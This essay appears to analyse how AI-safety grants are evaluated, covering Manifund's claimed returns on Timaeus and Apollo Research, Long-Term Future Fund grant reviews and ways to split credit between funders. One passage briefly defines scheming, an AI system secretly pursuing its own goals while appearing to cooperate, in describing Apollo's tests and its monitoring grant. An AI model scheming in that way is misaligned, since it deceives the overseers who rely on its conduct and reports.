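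Deciding whether to renew a grant is a useful check only if the next funder knows how the last grant went. A grantee with nothing to show for its first grant can apply elsewhere and present that grant as an endorsement. This became easier when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Several of its managers still make or advise on grants and can probably remember the worst cases, but a new regrantor would have to know whom to ask. Renewal decisions also come too late to help an employee who has already left because of a founder's behavior.

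The argument for light monitoring is weakest when a group has many small funders. Suppose eight people each give a group $20,000, and a follow-up would cost $1,000 and save each of them $150. None of them has a reason to pay for it alone, even though it would save them $1,200 in total. Something like this is common on Manifund. In February 2026, five regrantors gave Forethought a total of $365,000, in amounts from $5,000 to $200,000. The next month, four regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, which works on overseeing AI systems. Both groups may well have been checked carefully. But it would be absurd for the person giving $5,000 to audit the accounts, and they could easily assume that the person giving $200,000 had done so.

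Zhang describes donors who made this kind of assumption. Several told one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would support it and they could pay faster. The manager looked up the grants. In several cases the fund had already considered and rejected the project, but the donors had not asked about the result. In others, the manager doubted that the project would have passed.

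A funder can ask a project's other funders what they have checked with one email. On a platform where everything is public, the largest funder could also post a line or two about their checks, so that the others know what is left to check. For example, they might say that they spoke to two of the grantee's former colleagues but did not see any financial accounts.

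## What the funded groups went on to do

Timaeus is a strong example of what a fast first grant can lead to. It began in 2023 as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Four Manifund regrantors gave it $143,000 that August. In June 2026 it announced it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organization, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far.

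### How Manifund gets a 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as a startup and its donors as investors. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all sources in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides the second figure by the first:

$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 grant would have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total by then.

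Manifund treats all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same share of its impact every year. But in a real startup, each new round reduces the share that earlier investors hold. Suppose each year's donors bought 20 percent of Timaeus. The regrantors would have started with 4.8 percent in 2023, and the next three rounds would have cut this to 2.4 percent. If $32 million bought 20 percent in 2026, all of Timaeus would be worth $160 million (the same as Resolution's grant only by coincidence), and the regrantors' share would be worth $3.9 million. Their share would be worth more than $5.2 million only if donors bought less than about 12 percent a year.

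The result also depends on how much of Resolution to credit to Timaeus. Four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus. Manifund chose 20 percent to be conservative, because the grant may owe a lot to Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute and leads the new organization. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million is the base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The table repeats Manifund's calculation with other figures, ignoring the dilution of early shares.

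| Share of Resolution credited to Timaeus | Regrantors' stake, counting $160 million | Regrantors' stake, counting $108 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $3.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 20 percent | $7.6 million | $5.15 million |
| 50 percent | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

With Manifund's 20 percent and only the base grant, the stake falls just short of $5.2 million. The grant looks very good in most of these cases, but nobody can measure the percentage that determines whether it paid for the whole programme.

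### What a later grant measures

A more basic problem is that the grant is money for Resolution to spend, not a profit like the one an investor makes by selling shares in a startup that has grown. Resolution's research still has to justify the expense. The grant shows that Coefficient Giving expects a lot from the people involved, but Coefficient Giving could be wrong, and Resolution itself describes its research as a set of bets that could all fail.

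Its launch post credits Timaeus with pioneering the use in alignment research of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, and with applying it to models with billions of parameters. But the post adds that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. That includes Timaeus, although its research was promising enough to attract a great deal of money.

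The money available also grew over these years. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It had also started making much larger grants and urging its grantees to ask for more. A sixfold increase in the main funder's spending over two years will make many early grants look very successful by Manifund's method. Just as an investor's record should be compared with the market, dividing the 53-fold return by six gives a fairer measure of how well the regrantors chose. The result is about nine, which is still excellent.

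Timaeus might also have found its first money elsewhere. Later in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed recommended $455,400 for it, more than three times what the regrantors gave. The regrantors therefore probably sped up Timaeus's start rather than making it possible. Jesse Hoogland, one of its founders, says the money let the group begin months sooner. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, likewise credits the grant with speeding up the research by months. The regrantors may also deserve some credit for SFF's money, since Manifund thinks their public comments helped Timaeus raise it.

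Those months could be valuable. Manifund cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and concludes that starting a safety project three months earlier is worth a lot. This doesn't quite follow, because a three-month head start in 2023 will help at that point only if the group is still three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A group that had to wait for SFF's money might have caught up, or it might have lost a founder to another job.

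Two things count in the regrantors' favour. Richardson listed Timaeus among Manifund's best grants in 2025, before the merger, so Manifund had already singled it out when the $160 million arrived. Manifund's calculation also treats a dollar given in August 2023 the same as one given that autumn, after Timaeus had launched, so it probably undervalues the earlier, riskier funding.

Manifund would like early donors to be able to profit from such successes and fund more projects with the proceeds. A commenter on Manifund's post suggested a simpler version. If a small funder gives a group $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, the small funder would get its $50,000 back out of the second grant. This would give small funders a reason to go first instead of waiting for the bigger one. But it would also reward them for guessing what Coefficient Giving likes, just as SFF's impact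 futures reward Speculators for predicting its evaluators' decisions. Early backers of a project that Coefficient Giving rejected would get nothing back, even if its research turned out to be good.

### Apollo Research's first year of money

Apollo Research, the model-testing group, launched in May 2023 with eight people. It soon had money from every direction:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and SFF, before Manifund's grants | About $2 million |
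| Three Manifund regrantors, August to December 2023 | $335,000 |
| Lightspeed Grants | $277,169 |
| SFF speculation grant | $490,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn through SFC | $115,331 |

The last three rows add up to $882,500. The speculation grant may already be part of the earlier $2 million, so the total was about $2.7 million or $3.2 million. Manifund's regrantors provided 10 to 12 percent of it.

Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, and puts the return on its regrants at about ten times. Dividing $20 million by the first $2 million alone gives roughly that figure, while dividing by all the money in the table gives six to seven times.

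Apollo's work is better evidence of its value than the size of its investment round. Manifund credits it with running the first empirical tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, and with testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. Both companies had their own safety staff and did not have to let outsiders in, so they presumably found the tests useful. Apollo now has about 40 people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists it among 11 recipients of more than $5 million. Its grant is for building monitors to catch scheming by AI agents.

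But Apollo had $2 million and eight staff, and would very likely have done most of this without the regrantors. Their $335,000 may have paid for another researcher or two in the first year, which could be a good use of the money even though it didn't start Apollo.

### Smaller grants with visible products

In July 2023, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been an independent researcher for six months. Neuronpedia started as an idea for a game, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since used its open-source tools. Bloom used his grant to work for another six months and release SAE Lens, a software library for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. He also worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a similar project for its open models. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security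 Institute.

Other people's use of this software is a good sign, because researchers can easily switch if a free tool is bad. Lightspeed also recommended $52,000 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study", probably by the same Bloom. If so, the regrantors provided about a third of his known grants that year. The $2,500 was Neuronpedia's first funding, and it was small enough to be worth giving even with a small chance of success. Neuronpedia later got money from the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and two other funders.

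The largest of these grants was $190,000, which Dan Hendrycks gave in January 2024 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. They used it to pay consultants to write 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, including biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. The result was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Manifund calls it the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The grant's contribution is unusually clear because it paid for the questions to be written. The benchmark's effect on safety is harder to judge, since a model can score badly on such a test and still give useful answers to a determined user.

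ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, had a budget of $35,000 a year when two regrantors began giving it a total of $38,000 in September 2023. The grants were its first outside money, and they let its founder, Jordan Schneider, cut back on the consulting that supported him. ChinaTalk, which is not an alignment organization, now has five full-time staff and several funders, including Coefficient Giving.

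### Seven projects out of 201

Manifund presents these projects and Rob Long's research on AI consciousness to donors as its successes. It chose them with help from Claude Cowork, an AI tool that ranked its past grants. Manifund argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the programme's value.

This argument is right in principle, provided the failures did no harm. But it depends on a reliable estimate of what the successful grants caused, and for Timaeus the estimate ranges from a few months' head start to a large part of a $160 million organization.

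The seven projects received about $741,000, or 15 percent of the $5.1 million on Manifund's dashboard. The other 194 received about $4.4 million. Some of those are too recent to judge, and many were travel grants, which could never have become well known. But a donor deciding whether to give to the next round needs to know how grants usually turn out, and can't learn that from the seven best projects.

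These successes are also weak evidence that the regrantors choose well. If one in 200 early projects in the field becomes a great success, a funder that picks 201 of them at random has a 63 percent chance of backing at least one (1 − 0.995<sup>201</sup>). To show skill, Manifund would need more successes than other funders had with a similar number of similar projects.

Starting from the failures is just as misleading. *Review of past grants*, a forum post, examined a $100,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund made to Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the project had little visible output. The grant's main evaluator, a fund manager, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and would probably not make it again, but added that most early projects end this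 way and that the fund had made the grant when money was plentiful and good applications were hard to find.

The post's author had found many other disappointing grants, including some to video creators who made almost nothing and researchers who had not published a paper. Anyone who looks for disappointments among hundreds of speculative grants will find plenty, and the post, like Manifund's list, omits the total number of grants.

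The value of even a popular product can be hard to judge. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips reached more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had taken up alignment research because of it. Another knew several people who had found ideas about AI safety through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grantees of 2018 and 2019

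Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster who later became a Manifund regrantor, tried to count successes and failures alike. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at all 28 grants from two of the fund's rounds, in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by how they had turned out:

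| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, but the top two rows contain 48 percent of the grants and 41 percent of the money. Counting every grant with very little information as a success would raise the share of grants to 74 percent. The range is wide because the unclear grants were larger and more numerous than the clear failures.

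He deliberately kept his method quick, searching Google and two online forums for each grantee and mostly not contacting them. When he followed up on some of the grantees he could find little about, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Counting every grantee with little public record as a failure would therefore be too harsh. But grantees have little reason to announce that a project went nowhere, so some of them probably did fail.

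Two of Sempere's assessments are public. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, at a cost of about 7 cents a view if Miles received a similar grant each year. But Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, so not all the views could be credited to the fund. Sempere also could not tell how many viewers became researchers or donors, which mattered more than the number of views.

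The other grant was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organizer reported that the money had kept it open until 2020, and that it then supported itself and moved online, where it had 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere judged the grant to have been as successful as expected, but he relied mostly on the organizer's account because he could not read the centre's Russian website.

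A grant can do better than "expected" and still achieve very little if expectations were low. Sempere judged each grant mainly by whether it achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. This makes sense for 23 very different projects, but it counts a useful video series the same as a breakthrough. Hits-based giving depends on the size of the best results, so 11 successes could mean an outstanding portfolio or a mediocre one.

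His most useful finding for a grantmaker is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were significantly more successful. This supports the cautious approach of funding people after they have started a project unpaid and shown that they can do it. But that approach favours applicants with savings, and it would exclude some of the beginners whom first grants are supposed to help. The finding is also tentative, because it is based on only 23 grants.

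Sempere gave the full assessments to some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful. He did not publish them. He thought most of the unsuccessful grantees had taken reasonable risks, and that a mistaken public judgement could hurt them badly. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review. A fund manager commenting on the video game grant said that public reviews of past grants would be among their top priorities if they had more time.

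The best-known later evaluation, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), was useful to donors comparing funds, but it mainly covered how the Long-Term Future Fund chose grants and did not count how many projects had worked. It recommended the fund because the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money. Giving What We Can also knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks. It criticized the fund's slow replies and found its written reasons for grants too few and not good enough. Giving What We Can spent about 10 researcher-days on each organization it evaluated, including planning and correspondence.

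### Fifteen small Lightspeed grants

The 2023 Lightspeed list gives a rough picture of ordinary grants rather than famous ones. Lightspeed recommended between $20,000 and $45,000 each for 18 recipients. Three of them, including Timaeus, were also due much larger sums from SFF's programmes in the same announcement. The other 15 were recommended about $465,000 in total. The table shows which of those 15 appear in two later sources, SFF's 2025 recommendations and the list of Lightcone Commons evaluators in Manifund's November 2026 bulletin.

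| Later record | Recipients and 2023 amounts |
|---|---|
| In SFF's 2025 list | Catalyze Impact ($30,000) |
| Evaluator at Lightcone Commons in 2026 | Van Nostrand, for a study of stimulants ($22,500) |
| In neither | Acs Base Rate Forecast ($27,000), Amodo Design ($41,000), Bhatt ($40,000), Bilski ($30,000), Colbourn ($30,000), Fox ($32,500), Jones ($32,500), Khan ($20,000), Leveraging ESG for AIS ($30,056), LLM Safety Research ($44,000), PauseAI ($20,000), Schons ($40,400), Ward ($24,600) |

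Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations, is the clearest case of a small group that kept going. SFF recommended $74,000 for it in 2025, more than twice its Lightspeed grant. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, almost certainly the Van Nostrand on the 2023 list, went from receiving small grants to advising on large ones. Lightspeed recommended three grants under that surname, totaling $101,800.

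These sources don't show what happened to the 13 in the last row, which doesn't mean they failed, and some may be thriving. A study of war strategy can end with a report and need no more money. A researcher may have joined a company or a university, or found a different funder. Recipients also appear inconsistently in the lists, often by surname and topic in 2023 but usually by organization in 2025, so it would be easy to miss someone who founded a group under a new name. Finding out what happened would mean contacting each person.

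Recipients of larger grants were easier to find again. At least eight that Lightspeed recommended for more than $100,000, such as FAR AI and Palisade Research, appeared on SFF's 2025 list. This doesn't show that large grants work better, because Lightspeed gave more to groups that already had staff and plans, and such groups need to raise money every year. Fifteen grants from one funder in one year can't give a success rate for the field, but they show that ordinary small grants quickly drop out of the public record, while grants that led to organizations remain visible.

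### What a sound evaluation would need

An evaluator should begin with the full list of grants from a given period and decide what to look for before learning how they turned out. One commenter on the video game post suggested that funders also label their long shots in advance. Otherwise a funder can excuse any failure as a long shot and credit any success to good judgement. A short forecast would be even better, such as a 20 percent chance that the grantee will be working full-time in the field in two years. After a hundred such forecasts, the funder could check whether the predicted outcomes had happened about as often as expected.

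The evaluator would then have to ask the grantees, because web searches miss too much. The Long-Term Future Fund already had some of the information. A manager said grantees sent progress reports every six months, which the fund used when they reapplied. Spending two hours on each of the fund's roughly 820 grants, at $100 an hour, would cost $164,000, less than half a percent of the $35 million the fund gave away. Commenters suggested spending 2 to 8 percent of the budget on evaluation, which would pay for much more thorough work. To protect the grantees, the evaluator could publish the totals and show individual judgements only to the fund.

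Counting outcomes doesn't show what the money changed, because good applicants often do well without a grant. The evaluator also has to follow some of the people the funder turned down. Since the funder chose the stronger applications, it is better to compare people who only just got a grant with people who only just missed one than to compare all grantees with all rejected applicants.

The Long-Term Future Fund created an unusually good opportunity to measure the effect of its grants when it raised its funding threshold. An applicant with an average score of 2.7 would have received a grant in June 2023 but not in August. The fund's managers rated the June and August applicants with that score equally, so a later difference between the two groups would be some evidence of the money's effect. The evaluator would have to record who found other funding, since the managers were trying to find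 other funders for some of the August applicants. If most of those applicants found funding, the grants had less effect than they seemed to.

In its July 2026 funding round, grantmaking.ai funded 33 applicants and turned down about 58 whose proposals its reviewers had endorsed. An evaluator could also compare these two groups in 2028, but should arrange the comparison soon, while the applicants' contact details still work and the grantees remember what they would have done without the money.

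Neither comparison is likely to measure the biggest successes. If one project in 100 becomes a great success, a group of 70 has about an even chance of containing none, so luck could easily decide which group looks better. An evaluator can learn more from common outcomes, such as whether people finished the project, published something others used, or stayed in the field. The rare successes have to be studied one at a time, through careful histories that include interviews with the founders and the other funders about what they would have done otherwise.

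The last problem is how to divide credit between funders. Suppose a project would be worth 100 units with both an early grant and a later one. It would be worth 60 with only the early grant, because it would run out of money, and 80 with only the later one, because it would start late. It would not exist without at least one of them. If both funders claim the whole project, they claim 200 units between them. If each claims only what would be lost without its own grant, the early funder gets 20 and the later one 40, and nobody gets credit for the other 40.

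The Shapley value, a method from game theory that Sempere mentions in his assessment of Miles, avoids both problems by averaging over the orders in which the funders could have joined:

| Order | Credit to early funder | Credit to later funder |
|---|---|---|
| Early funder joins first | 60 | 40 |
| Later funder joins first | 20 | 80 |
| Average | 40 | 60 |

The averages add up to exactly 100, so a donor can compare or add funders' records without double counting. But a funder deciding whether to make the early grant should look at the 20 units if it is sure the other funder will pay. If it isn't sure, the grant could be worth up to 60. For Timaeus, the answer depends on how likely SFF's money looked in August 2023, before the group launched.
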